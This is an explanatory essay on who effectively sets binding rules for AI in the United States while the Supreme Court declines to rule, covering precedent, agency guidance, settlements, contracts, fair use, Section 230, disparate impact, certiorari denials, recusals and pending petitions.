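# Who sets binding rules for AI when top courts decline to rule

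## Courts, agencies, settlements and contracts: who is bound by what

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence in the United States work under laws that mostly predate the technology. Copyright law determines whether a company may copy books and articles to train a model. Section 230, a 1996 statute, limits lawsuits against online services over what other people post. Civil-rights statutes forbid discrimination in hiring and housing, whether a manager or software makes the choice. The Supreme Court's reading of a federal statute binds every other US court, but the Court has not yet ruled on how any of these laws applies to the main uses of AI. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reported that, as of 5 November 2026, US courts had still not settled how copyright law applies to training.

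Companies have to act without a ruling from the top courts, so they take their rules from trial judges, appeals courts, federal agencies, settlements of other companies' lawsuits and the contracts they sign. These sources differ a great deal in whom they bind, which news coverage tends to obscure. "A court has ruled" can describe an opinion that applies across nine states or one that binds only the two sides in the case.

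### The courts

In the federal system, 94 district courts hold trials, 13 courts of appeals review their decisions, and the Supreme Court sits above both, according to the Justice Department's *Introduction To The Federal Court System*. Lawyers call the courts of appeals "circuits". Twelve each cover a region, and the Federal Circuit hears appeals on certain subjects, such as patents, from the whole country.

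Three judges normally hear an appeal. Once they publish their opinion, no later panel of the same court can overrule it. Only the full court (in a rare en banc hearing), the Supreme Court, or Congress, by rewriting the statute, can override it. Three of the Ninth Circuit's 29 judges can therefore settle the law for years in a California AI company's home courts.

The losing side may then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case by granting certiorari. The Court grants fewer than 1% of these requests, and a denial leaves the lower ruling in place without deciding whether it was right. According to the Justice Department, the Court typically steps in when courts around the country have reached conflicting decisions or when a case contains an egregious error. A disagreement between federal appeals courts on the same legal question is called a circuit split.

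Each state also runs its own courts, which handle most contract and personal-injury cases. U.S. Courts' *Comparing Federal & State Courts* describes them as the final arbiters of state law. A federal judge who hears a claim under state law must therefore follow that state's highest court. The Supreme Court can review state court decisions on federal law, but most state judges do not consider themselves bound by the lower federal courts on federal questions.

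According to MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026), a Nevada state court allowed the attorney general to pursue claims that Meta designed its services to addict young users. In August 2026, Meta asked the U.S. Supreme Court to review that ruling, citing the First Amendment and Section 230. Although Nevada lies within the Ninth Circuit, the Ninth Circuit cannot review the state court's ruling.

State courts have a different role in each of the three fields. Congress has reserved copyright suits for federal courts. Defendants raise Section 230 in both federal and state courts. Most states have their own discrimination laws alongside the federal ones, so an employer can win under one and lose under the other.

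### Judgments and precedents

A court's judgment settles the dispute between the parties, who must obey it. The opinion explaining the judgment may also become a precedent, a ruling that later courts must follow.

The Third Circuit issued the first appellate ruling on AI training and fair use on 29 September 2026. It upheld a Delaware trial court's finding of infringement against Ross Intelligence, a startup, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross had developed an AI-powered legal search tool with material derived from the headnotes of Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Headnotes are short summaries of the legal points in a court opinion. The judgment changes almost nobody's conduct because Ross is defunct, but federal trial judges in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania must now follow the precedent.

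Judges in the Third Circuit must follow the ruling on the points the panel had to decide to resolve the case, known as the holding. The panel's other remarks are not binding. The panel stressed that Ross was not a generative AI case, which leaves a judge with a chatbot case some freedom. The lawyers in Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* nonetheless expect litigants to start testing almost at once how far the reasoning extends.

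Federal district court opinions do not create binding precedent. In a footnote to *Camreta v. Greene* (2011), the Supreme Court explained that a district judge's decision does not bind judges in other districts, other judges in the same district, or even the same judge in a different case. When prosecutors defended a phone search by citing a 2007 federal trial decision that had upheld a similar one, Kansas judges relied on that footnote to answer that the decision was not binding.

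A district court's opinion is persuasive authority, which other judges may follow but don't have to. A circuit court's ruling has the same status outside its own region. A district opinion can still matter a lot when a question is new, because the next judge will probably read it, and so will lawyers who advise companies with the same problem.

### Agencies, orders and agreements

Federal agencies make rules in two different ways. One is to issue regulations, which administrative lawyers call "legislative rules" and which have the force of law. An agency needs authority from Congress to issue a regulation, and under the Administrative Procedure Act it must usually publish a proposal, take public comments and publish the final text at least 30 days before it takes effect.

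Guidance is an agency's published view of what the law requires, issued without that procedure. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021) divides it into interpretive rules, which explain how the agency reads a statute or regulation, and policy statements, which explain how it plans to use its discretion, such as which violations it will pursue first. An agency can issue or withdraw guidance quickly.

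The Supreme Court's *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Assn* (2015) arose after the Labor Department repeatedly changed its interpretation of the law. In 1999 and 2001 the department said mortgage-loan officers were entitled to the minimum wage and limits on hours. In 2006, after revising its regulations, it decided they were not. In 2010 it returned to its earlier view. It invited no public comment on any of these interpretations. Mortgage lenders sued, and the Court held that an agency can change an interpretation without a comment period if it could issue the original without one. The justices added that interpretive rules lack the force of law.

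Justice Scalia agreed with the result but thought the last point naive. He wrote that when courts deferred to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, as they often did then, the agency could use interpretive rules "not just to advise the public, but also to bind them". That objection is much weaker now. The Court told judges in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) to interpret statutes themselves, and judges still defer to an agency's reading of its own regulations, but more narrowly.

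A document's label does not determine its legal status. The Congressional Research Service contrasts two cases about the Environmental Protection Agency. In the first, the agency told its own staff to recommend limits on mining permits. The D.C. Circuit declined to review the document because it compelled no company to do anything and state authorities could ignore it. In the second, the agency instructed state authorities to fix weak pollution-monitoring terms in permits. The court reviewed this document, despite the document's standard disclaimer, because companies needed those permits and would be affected.

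Courts and private parties also make rules. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. A consent order is a settlement that a court or agency enters as an order, so breaching it violates the order as well as the agreement. In a class settlement, a judge approves a deal that binds every member of a defined group who does not opt out, including people who never read the notice. A contract binds those who agreed to it, and they can enforce it in court.

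| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | What a breach costs | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Everyone within its terms | Agencies, prosecutors or private plaintiffs, through the courts | Damages, fines or other penalties in the statute | The legislature; a court can strike it down |
| Regulation | Everyone within its terms, and the agency | The agency; sometimes private plaintiffs | Penalties under the parent statute | The agency, after new notice and comment; Congress; a court can set it aside |
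| Guidance | As a rule, no one outside the agency | No one directly; the agency can sue under the underlying law | Nothing in itself; a greater risk of investigation | The agency, at any time |
| Appeals court precedent | Federal trial courts in the circuit and later panels | Those courts, in later cases | For a judge, reversal; for a company, a lost lawsuit | The full circuit court, the Supreme Court or Congress |
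| Judgment for damages | The parties | The winner, through the court | Seizure of assets | A higher court on appeal |
| Injunction | The defendant, its agents, and others who knowingly help it | The winner, through the court | Contempt: fines, in extreme cases jail | The issuing court or a higher one |
| Consent order | The party that agreed to it | The court or agency that entered it | Contempt or civil penalties | The issuing court or agency |
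| Class settlement | The defendant and all class members who did not opt out | The court that approved it | An order to perform, then contempt | The parties, with the court's approval |
| Contract | The parties | Either party, by lawsuit or arbitration | Damages; loss of the licence or service | The parties; one side alone where the terms allow it |

### One rule in six forms

The table covers rules that are binding in law, meaning a court or agency can enforce them against the party concerned. Other rules are binding in practice. No one could enforce them directly against a company, but companies follow them because ignoring them would cost too much. The rule "do not train on pirated books" illustrates the difference when it is put in six different places.

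If Congress writes the rule into the Copyright Act, every developer in the country must obey it from the day the statute takes effect, and every court must apply it. The exception is a developer that copies the books abroad, since US copyright law generally stops at the border. That developer might still choose to comply to keep American customers. Courts would still have to decide questions such as whether a "pirated" book includes a scan that someone made from a library copy.

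Suppose the Ninth Circuit announces the rule in deciding a case. Only the losing defendant must obey the judgment, but any federal judge in the circuit's nine western states would have to rule against a developer that did the same thing, so the rule is legally binding on companies that can be sued there. A developer in Texas could ask its own circuit to disagree, but a favorable ruling would give it limited protection, because a copyright owner can sue wherever a court has jurisdiction over the company, and for a company with nationwide business that is usually more than one place. The Third Circuit's position in Ross is similar, because many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware and can be sued there.

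A district judge who announces the same rule binds only the defendant in that case, and another judge in the same court may rule the opposite way. Other developers will probably still follow the rule because copyright damages can be so large. A court can award between $750 and $30,000 for each registered work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For a developer with 100,000 pirated books, the minimum is $75 million, and the maximum for wilful infringement is $15 billion. If its lawyers put the chance of losing a similar case at one in ten, the expected cost at the lowest rate is $7.5 million, compared with $3 million to buy the same books at $30 each. Buying them would remove the piracy claim, though it wouldn't settle whether training on them is fair use.

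The closest real opinion, *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), is narrower than the hypothetical one. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026), the judge analysed the use of books for training separately from Anthropic's storage of pirated copies in a central library. A developer that took the opinion to mean "do not train on pirated books" would be following a rule the judge did not quite set.

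A rule issued as agency guidance does not bind developers. Whether they follow it depends largely on what the agency can do next. The Copyright Office registers works and advises Congress, but it cannot sue infringers. When it reported in May 2025 that some training uses may qualify as fair use and others may not, it could influence developers only by persuading judges, lawmakers or company lawyers. The same statement from the Federal Trade Commission, which can open an investigation and bring a case, would change behaviour much faster. The Congressional Research Service reports a related argument from scholars that regulated companies may feel pressure to follow guidance even when the agency never meant to bind them.

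A settlement term binds the developer that agreed to it. In a class action settlement, the authors in the class who did not opt out also give up the claims it covers. The settlement imposes no duty on rival developers, and no judge has decided that the conduct was illegal. But rivals now know roughly how much such a claim settles for, and the lawyers who brought the first suit know how to bring another. Developers with pirated books in their files therefore have good reason to remove them, while those that never used pirated books can ignore the settlement.

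Last, a publisher licenses its catalogue to a developer on condition that the developer trains on no pirated books from any source. The clause binds only that developer, and only the publisher can enforce it. But the clause can spread, because the developer will want the same promise from the firms that supply its data. And if most large publishers insist on it, any developer that wants licensed books has to accept it. A few private companies could then produce something close to the statute, but only for developers that need their licences.

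### Training and fair use

Copyright gives authors control over copying, and training a model involves making copies of the works in its training data. Fair use is the US copyright defence that permits some unlicensed copying. The text in govinfo, the federal government's online collection of official documents, names purposes such as criticism, news reporting, teaching and research, and then gives four factors for courts to consider. Put plainly, the four in the short list of the University of Rochester's *Section 107* come to these questions:

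1. Why did the copier use the work, and in what way?
2. What kind of work is it?
3. How much of it did the copier take, and how important was that part?
4. What does the copying do to the sales the original could make, or to its value?

Under the first factor, courts ask whether the copier is doing something new with the work or merely replacing it, and whether the use is commercial. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), the Supreme Court called a use with a new purpose or character "transformative". In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Court weighed this factor against a commercial user whose work served much the same purpose as the original. AI developers argue that using works to teach a model patterns of language is a new purpose. Authors reply that a commercial product that writes books is in the same business as they are.

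The second factor gives a novel more protection than a table of facts. The third generally counts against developers because they copy whole works, although they argue that users see little or none of the original text. Much of the dispute is now about the fourth factor, market harm. Everyone agrees that a model that gives users copies of a novel hurts the novelist's sales, but the parties disagree on whether the relevant harm also includes lost fees for training licences, or competition from large numbers of books that copy no particular one.

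No single factor is decisive, and the defendant carries the burden of proof. Judges weigh the factors on the facts of each case, so even a Supreme Court decision on one developer's model would leave room to argue about the next.

### Section 230 and AI products

A newspaper that prints a defamatory letter can be liable for it as the letter's publisher. Section 230 removes that risk for online services. Under subsection (c)(1) (text at govinfo), no provider or user of an interactive computer service "shall be treated as the publisher ..." of information "provided by another information content provider". The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible in whole or in part for creating or developing the information. Someone defamed by a post can therefore sue its author but generally not the site.

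How the statute applies to AI depends mostly on two of its words, "publisher" and "another". When a feed uses AI to choose what each user sees, the posts come from other people, so the statute covers them. Plaintiffs and platforms dispute whether it also covers the choice of posts. Plaintiffs call the recommendation the company's own conduct. Platforms answer that selecting and arranging material is what publishers do, so a suit over the ranking treats them as publishers, which the statute forbids.

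For text that a chatbot writes, the Section 230 dispute is over whether "another" provider supplied it. If the chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, it is hard to name anyone else who provided that sentence. The company can point out that the user's prompt called for the answer and that the model drew on text by others. On a plain reading, this seems the weaker side of the argument, because being responsible "in part" is enough to make the company a content provider too. Section 230 also doesn't help a developer in a copyright suit, since Congress exempted intellectual property law from it.

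### Biased algorithms and disparate impact

Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, the kind most people think of, such as an employer rejecting an applicant because of her race or sex. Disparate impact is discrimination shown by a neutral practice's unequal effect on a protected group, without proof of intent. It matters for AI because software has no motives. A program that ranks job applicants may never receive their sex as an input and still forward 60 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, perhaps because it has learned to mark down gaps in employment.

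The idea comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma or a pass on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Neither had a significant connection to performance, and both excluded Black workers disproportionately. According to FindLaw's summary, a unanimous Supreme Court held such practices illegal unless they relate to the job, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, in 1991.

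A claim now has three steps. The plaintiff must first identify a particular practice and show that it causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer does so, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that causes less disparity.

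The opening step is difficult with software, because a model may combine hundreds of inputs and nobody can say which caused the harm. Under the 1991 amendments, if a plaintiff shows that the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice.

How much "business necessity" requires of employers is disputed. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) gives the narrowest official reading so far. The office, which advises the executive branch on legal questions, concluded in June 2026 that an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. It also concluded that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are presumptively job-related. Its main argument is that fear of liability pushes employers into decisions based on race. For example,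 New Haven's fire department risked one lawsuit if it kept the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better, and another if it discarded them because of race.

The worry is real, and the Supreme Court took it seriously when it ruled against New Haven in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The opinion is harder to accept as a reading of the statute, because *Griggs* held that Congress aimed at the consequences of employment practices and "not simply the motivation", and Congress kept the doctrine twenty years later.

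The opinion binds only the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which asked for it, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Another firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, notes that it neither amends Title VII nor binds courts. Applicants can still sue, so an employer that stops checking its software for bias gains some protection from the federal government but none from its own applicants. For this reason, Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes the choice as more complicated than before.

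Title VII covers employers, employment agencies, unions and training programmes, and a software company that sells a screening tool is not obviously any of these. The employer that bought the tool is covered, but it may have no access to the model and no way to find out why the model ranks people as it does. Statutes also differ on whether unequal results are enough for a claim. The Supreme Court has recognised disparate-impact claims in housing, whereas Title VI, which governs programmes that receive federal money, forbids only intentional discrimination. A landlord could therefore face a claim over the unequal results of scoring software, while a federally funded clinic using the same software might face no such claim under Title VI.

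## The ways a top court leaves a question undecided

The Supreme Court can leave a legal question undecided in four ways. The justices can deny certiorari, take the case but decide it on another ground, postpone a request for an urgent order, or recuse themselves in numbers that leave the Court without a quorum. These outcomes have different effects on the lower court's ruling.

### Four votes out of nine

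A petition for certiorari succeeds if four of the nine justices vote to grant it, one fewer than it usually takes to win the case. This "rule of four" is a custom and does not appear in any statute. The justices vote in private and normally don't publish the count or their reasons.

The Supreme Court received 4,223 filings in the term that began in October 2023, according to Chief Justice Roberts's year-end report for 2024. It heard 59 cases in the term that began in October 2025, according to Bomboy (2026) in *The Supreme Court in Review*. If filings stayed near that level, the Court heard about one case for every 70 filings. Most filings come from people who cannot pay the fee, many of them prisoners, and few of those succeed, so a company with experienced lawyers has better odds. Its petition still competes with petitions from every other area of federal law. The Intellectual Property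 Owners Association counted two intellectual property decisions in the whole term in its *Supreme Court's IP Term in Review* (2026).

### What a denial means

The standard account of a denial comes from *Maryland v. Baltimore Radio Show* (1950). A Baltimore judge had fined radio stations for contempt after they broadcast reports that a murder suspect had confessed. Maryland's highest court threw out the convictions, and the Supreme Court refused to hear the state's appeal. Justice Frankfurter wrote separately so that nobody would take the refusal for approval. He explained that a denial means only that fewer than four justices wanted to hear the case. The others might think the petition came too late, the record was unclear, or lower courts should work on the question for longer. "Wise adjudication has its own time for ripening," he wrote. Frankfurter spoke only for himself, but the full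 Court had said in 1923 that a denial expresses no opinion on the merits.

People still misread denials, as they did with *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the only case in which the Court has turned away a question about AI authorship. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture made by a system he had built, the Creativity Machine, naming the machine as the author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused because its rules require a human author. The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal, and the Supreme Court denied Thaler's petition without comment on 2 March 2026.

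Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, concludes that the justices "agreed with" the government and the appeals court by denying the appeal. They may have, but the denial isn't evidence of it, because the government had given them a reason to refuse the case whatever they thought of the ruling. Solicitor General John Sauer, who represents the federal government before the Court, told them that the case concerned only whether a machine can be an author and raised no broader question about registering works made with AI.

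Thaler disclaimed any traditional human contribution to the picture, so his case could not settle how much a person must contribute to own the copyright in an AI-assisted work. Most people who use image generators need an answer to that question. The D.C. Circuit's opinion does not rule out copyright for them, because it requires only that the author be human and allows that author to use AI.

The ruling binds federal trial judges in Washington, D.C., while the Copyright Office applies its rule to applicants everywhere. Schneider (2026) notes in *The Final Word?* that the Court had earlier refused Thaler's parallel case about AI as an inventor under patent law, and that the new denial does not necessarily prevent later suits. Thaler's lawyers had warned that a refusal would do irreversible harm to the creative industry's use of AI during "critically important years". A denial has little effect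 on legal doctrine, but it may harm people who need an answer soon as much as a loss would.

### Taking a case and avoiding its question

The Court came closest to interpreting Section 230 in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023). Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student, died in the Islamic State's 2015 attacks on Paris. Her family sued Google under the Anti-Terrorism Act, arguing that YouTube's recommendation algorithms had promoted the group's videos. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred most of the claims, and the justices agreed to decide whether the statute protects recommendations.

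Zehmer, a partner at the law firm Covington, recounts that the justices seemed worried at oral argument about where to draw a line and what damage a wrong one might do. Justice Kagan joked that she and her colleagues were not "the nine greatest experts on the Internet". Justice Gorsuch brought up AI that writes poetry and polemics, suggesting that its output goes beyond selecting other people's material and so falls outside the statute's protection. A remark at argument has no legal force, but it is one of the few public signs of how a justice might approach a chatbot case.

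The Court's unsigned three-page opinion did not interpret Section 230. On the same day, in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the justices rejected a similar claim by another victim's family. They held that platforms do not aid a terrorist attack merely by hosting and recommending a group's posts in the same way as everyone else's. The Gonzalez family's lawyers had conceded that their allegations were materially identical to those in *Taamneh*. Since the family's claim would probably fail anyway, the Court saw no need to decide whether Section 230 also blocked it.

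The justices set aside the Ninth Circuit's judgment and told that court to reconsider the case in light of *Taamneh*, whereas denying review would have left the judgment in place. The practical difference was small, because older Ninth Circuit precedents that protected recommendations still bound judges in the western states. *Taamneh* gave platforms a defence that does not depend on immunity, but it works mainly against claims that they helped someone else commit a wrong. It is much weaker against state-law claims that the product itself is defective, which many plaintiffs now bring.

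### The Section 230 denials

Before and after *Gonzalez*, the Court turned away a series of petitions about the statute. The main ones were:

| Petition | Denied | Ruling left standing | Separate opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Force v. Facebook* | 18 May 2020 | Second Circuit: Facebook is immune from claims that it recommended Hamas posts | None |
| *Malwarebytes v. Enigma* | 13 October 2020 | Ninth Circuit: no immunity for blocking a rival's software for anticompetitive reasons | Thomas, agreeing with the denial |
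| *Doe v. Facebook* | 7 March 2022 | Texas Supreme Court: immunity bars most of a trafficking victim's claims, but one may proceed | Thomas, agreeing with the denial |
| *Doe v. Reddit* | 30 May 2023 | Ninth Circuit: the statute's sex-trafficking exception applies only if the site itself knowingly took part | None |
| *Doe v. Snap* | 2 July 2024 | Fifth Circuit: Snap is immune from a suit over a teacher who groomed a student on Snapchat | Thomas, joined by Gorsuch, dissenting |
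| *Doe v. X* | 18 May 2026 | Ninth Circuit: immunity covers some claims over child abuse images, but not those about reporting | None |

Justice Thomas has used three of these cases to make his own argument about Section 230. In *Malwarebytes*, which concerned the part of the statute that protects blocking software, he agreed that the Court should refuse the case but argued that lower courts had read Section 230 too broadly since the 1990s. Defamation law traditionally holds a distributor such as a newsstand, unlike a publisher, liable only if it knows or should know that the material is unlawful. The statute mentions publishers and speakers, and Thomas doubted that Congress also meant to protect distributors who know what they are carrying. He also questioned rulings that shielded companies from claims about the design of their own products. This matters for AI because a plaintiff who cannot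 sue over a post may be able to sue over the software that chose it.

In *Doe v. Facebook*, Thomas agreed with the denial because the Supreme Court can review state courts only after a final judgment, and the Texas court had let one of the victim's claims go ahead. In 2024 he dissented from the denial in *Doe v. Snap*. He objected that platforms describe their feeds as their own speech when they invoke the First Amendment and as other people's speech when they invoke Section 230, and he warned that "there is danger in delay". Only Gorsuch joined him. That made two public votes to hear the case, and four are needed.

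*Doe v. X* looked like a strong candidate for review. The Supreme Court's docket page, *No. 25-949* (2026), lists supporting briefs from Florida and 16 other states, Senator Josh Hawley and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The justices denied the petition in one line, with no noted dissent. The denial does not show that Thomas and Gorsuch changed their minds, because a justice can vote to hear a case without publishing the vote, or can want the Court to take up the issue but not in that particular case.

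### Putting off a request

The justices can defer an application, which is a request for a temporary order while a case continues in the lower courts. The example closest to AI policy involves Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office. The Trump administration dismissed her in May 2025, just after her office released its report on AI training. She sued, and the D.C. Circuit let her keep working during the litigation. The administration asked the justices to let it remove her in the meantime. In November 2025 they postponed the decision until they had considered two other disputes over presidential firings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Lets Copyright Office Head Stay in Job for Now* (2025). Justice Thomas would have granted the request.

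The dispute was about the president's power to fire officials, and a ruling on it would not have affected copyright doctrine. Still, the delay determined who ran the office that advises Congress on AI and copyright. A deferral keeps the lower court's order in force, so the party that order favors keeps the benefit until the justices act.

### When too few justices can sit

Federal law requires six justices for a quorum. On 19 October 2026 the Court had only five for *BMG Rights Management v. Vetter*, a copyright dispute over the 1962 song "Double Shot (Of My Baby's Love)". The Fifth Circuit had ruled that a songwriter who uses a statutory right to take back a song after several decades recovers the foreign rights as well as the American ones. Music publishers asked the justices to reverse.

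The Supreme Court's docket page for *No. 25-1391* (2026) shows that Justices Sotomayor, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson took no part in the order. The remaining justices concluded that the Court could not hear the case in its next term either, so a statute required them to affirm the judgment as if the Court had divided equally. An equal division ends the case for the parties but sets no precedent. The law professor Vladeck (2026) writes in *Bonus 258* that the practical effect is the same as a denial of review.

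The justices gave no reason for sitting out. Hicks (2026), in *Supreme Court Can’t Take up Copyright Case*, points to a likely one, which is that all four have book deals with Penguin Random House, whose parent company, the German media group Bertelsmann, also owns BMG. An earlier case supports that explanation. In May 2025 the Court lost its quorum in *Baker v. Coates*, in which Bertelsmann was a defendant, because the same four justices and Justice Alito recused themselves, according to Bloomberg Law's *Five Justices Sit Out as Court Affirms Coates Copyright Win* (2025). *Multiple Recusals Finally in Petition Involving Justices’ Book Publisher* (2025), from the court-transparency group Fix the Court, does not list Alito among the justices who publish with Penguin Random House. He evidently saw no conflict in *Vetter*, where he twice gave BMG more time to file.

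Justices have not always stepped aside for this reason. The ABA Journal reported that Sotomayor and Gorsuch had taken part in earlier petitions involving Penguin Random House, even though the publisher had paid Sotomayor more than $3 million. Each justice decides whether to take part in a case, and no one can overrule that decision.

The same conflict could easily arise in an AI case. BMG sued Anthropic in California in March 2026 over 493 songs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *BMG sues Anthropic for infringement*. If that suit reached the Supreme Court and the same four justices withdrew, the Ninth Circuit's ruling would stand, whichever side had won there. Lower courts avoid this problem by assigning another judge, which the Supreme Court cannot do. Vladeck argues that one company now has "an effective exemption" from review in a wide variety of its cases.

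Other publishers' suits carry less risk. Hachette, Cengage, Elsevier and the novelist Scott Turow sued Google in July 2026 over the training of its Gemini models, according to The Next Web's *Publishers sue Google over Gemini AI training*, and Bertelsmann owns none of those three publishers. American justices have no role in Penguin Random House's own case against OpenAI, because its German arm filed it in Munich, according to Bertelsmann's *Penguin Random House Verlagsgruppe Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

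Authors' suits against AI companies raise a different conflict of interest, because justices write books too. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic’s $1.5 Billion AI Deal Covers Trump, Four Justices* (2025) found books by Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan and Gorsuch among the works covered by Anthropic's settlement over pirated copies, which made the justices eligible for up to $3,100 a title. Stephen Gillers, a law professor at New York University, thought the sum was too small to disqualify anyone. Tonja Jacobi of Emory University thought the justices should tell their publishers not to claim the money, to avoid any appearance of bias when a case on AI training reaches the Court.

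Gillers is probably right about a payment from a finished case. A justice who belonged to the class in a live suit would have a more direct stake, since the outcome would determine whether the justice got paid. The settlement and the Penguin Random House list together involve six justices, and the Court would lack a quorum in any case that disqualified four of them. Shareholdings could add to the number, since several large AI developers are public companies. Hicks cites a Fix the Court tally in which stock ownership accounted for 27 of the justices' 82 recusals in the last term.

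All of this can keep the justices from deciding a particular case, but they can still settle its legal question in another. If they cannot hear BMG's suit against Anthropic, they can answer the same fair-use question in a suit between parties with whom they have no ties. The harm is greater when a question rarely comes up. Law360's *Copyright Ruling Leaves Worldwide Rights In Legal Limbo* reported that, after *Vetter*, music companies may face different rules on foreign rights in different places. They may wait years for another suitable case.

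### Does the Court avoid AI?

In copyright, ordinary caution, rather than a policy, explains nearly all of this record. Until the Third Circuit ruled against Ross Intelligence in September 2026, no appeals court had decided whether AI training is fair use, so the justices had no such ruling to review. There is still no circuit split, because only one circuit has ruled. Most of the other suits are in trial courts, and parties sometimes settle before an appeal can produce a precedent.

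The Court's handling of *Google v. Oracle*, an earlier software dispute, suggests that waiting is normal. Oracle sued Google in 2010 for copying parts of the Java programming language's code into Android. The justices declined to hear the case in 2015, when the only jury to consider fair use had deadlocked. They took it in 2019, after a second trial and another appeal, and ruled for Google in 2021. Even then they did not decide whether copyright protects that kind of code, which was the question in the first petition. They assumed that it does and held that Google's copying was fair use.

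The Court has also decided cases that shape AI disputes but are not about AI. In *Warhol*, issued on 18 May 2023, the same day as *Gonzalez*, it told judges to look at the specific use the copyright owner complains of. Authors now cite that instruction against developers whose models can write novels.

In March 2026 the Court ruled in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* that an internet provider is not liable for its customers' piracy merely because it knew about the piracy and kept serving them. The record companies had to show that Cox intended the infringement, either by encouraging it or by offering a service designed for it. An AI company whose users prompt a model to reproduce a song will want to rely on *Cox*. The songwriter can answer that Cox only carried data, whereas the model produces the copy itself, which would make its developer a direct infringer. *Cox* provides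 no defense for a developer accused of copying works to train a model.

Caution is a weaker explanation for the Court's silence on Section 230. The Second Circuit held in *Force* that the statute covers algorithmic recommendations, while the Third Circuit held in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) that a platform's recommendations can be its own speech, which the statute does not protect. The Court normally looks for that kind of conflict, yet it denied review in *Doe v. X* almost two years after *Anderson*. *Doe v. X* was mainly about removing and reporting illegal images, so it would have been an awkward case for settling a dispute about recommendations. But the justices have faced the question since 2023, and at the *Gonzalez* argument they seemed reluctant to disturb a statute that much of the internet depends on.

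The Court's last major ruling on disparate-impact discrimination came in 2015, when it recognised such claims in housing by five votes to four. That was before most employers or landlords used AI to screen people, so it is hard to describe the lack of a major ruling since then as avoiding AI.

### Petitions that could end the silence

Ross Intelligence wants the Supreme Court to decide whether training can be fair use. It announced this within days of losing, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026), but first asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case. PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026) reported its request for an extension to 3 November. Ross argued in its rehearing petition that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", quoted in Law360's *Westlaw AI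 Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. The court refused on 2 December 2026, and Ross's lawyers say they will go to the Supreme Court, according to Faisal's *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (2026).

A losing party has 90 days to petition the Supreme Court after an appeals court denies rehearing, which gives Ross until 2 March 2027. A justice can add up to 60 days, as Justice Kagan did in *Doe v. X*. The Court disposed of that petition 101 days after the victims filed it. If it moved as quickly with Ross, it would vote on whether to hear the case around June 2027, and if it took the case, it would probably rule by the summer of 2028. The justices could also ask the Solicitor General for the government's view first, as they did in *Cox*, which would add months.

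By the Court's usual criteria, the petition is more likely to fail than succeed. There is no circuit split, Ross is defunct, its product was not generative AI, and the Third Circuit heard the appeal before the trial court had finished the case. In the petition's favour, the question affects a whole industry, and many companies would prefer an early answer to a decade of conflicting ones. If the justices decline the case, the Third Circuit's ruling will keep the force it already has, and the next developer to lose in another circuit can bring the question to the Court again.

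Meta's petition against the Nevada Supreme Court's ruling on addictive design, No. 26-185, is further along. The *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, due by 10 August 2026, asks whether Section 230 bars claims over how a service presents other people's posts, and whether the First Amendment protects those choices. By Meta's count, the Nevada court is in the minority of an 8–4 conflict. That count includes state courts, so it overstates the split among federal circuits, but the Supreme Court also resolves conflicts involving state courts.

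Nevada's judges distinguish the content of posts from features such as endless scrolling, which they regard as content-neutral. Meta compares these features to a newspaper's decisions about how much to print and what to put on the front page.

The petition may share a weakness with *Doe v. Facebook*, because the Supreme Court can review only final state judgments and Nevada's suit is still at an early stage. Meta cites *Atlantic Richfield v. Christian* (2020), in which the justices reviewed a state supreme court's decision on a special writ, treating the writ proceeding as a separate case that had ended. Meta also reached the Nevada Supreme Court by asking for a writ. If the justices accept that comparison, they can hear the petition without waiting for a trial.

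If the Court takes as long as it did in *Doe v. X* or *Vetter*, it would vote between mid-November and mid-December 2026 on a petition filed on 10 August. The Court can usually decide a case in the same term if it grants review by mid-January, so it could rule by the summer of 2027. The ruling might still not interpret Section 230. Meta has asked two questions, and if it wins on the First Amendment, the justices could leave the statute uninterpreted, as they did in *Gonzalez*. A ruling on feeds also would not settle who is responsible for text that a chatbot writes, because Meta's case concerns posts that other people wrote.

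## Agency guidance and voluntary frameworks

An artist who wants to register an AI-assisted picture has to deal with the Copyright Office now, whatever the Supreme Court may decide later. The office has published guidance giving its view of which parts of such a picture copyright can protect. The guidance lacks the force of law, so she may argue against it, but that can take years. The alternative is to fill in the form the way the office asks.

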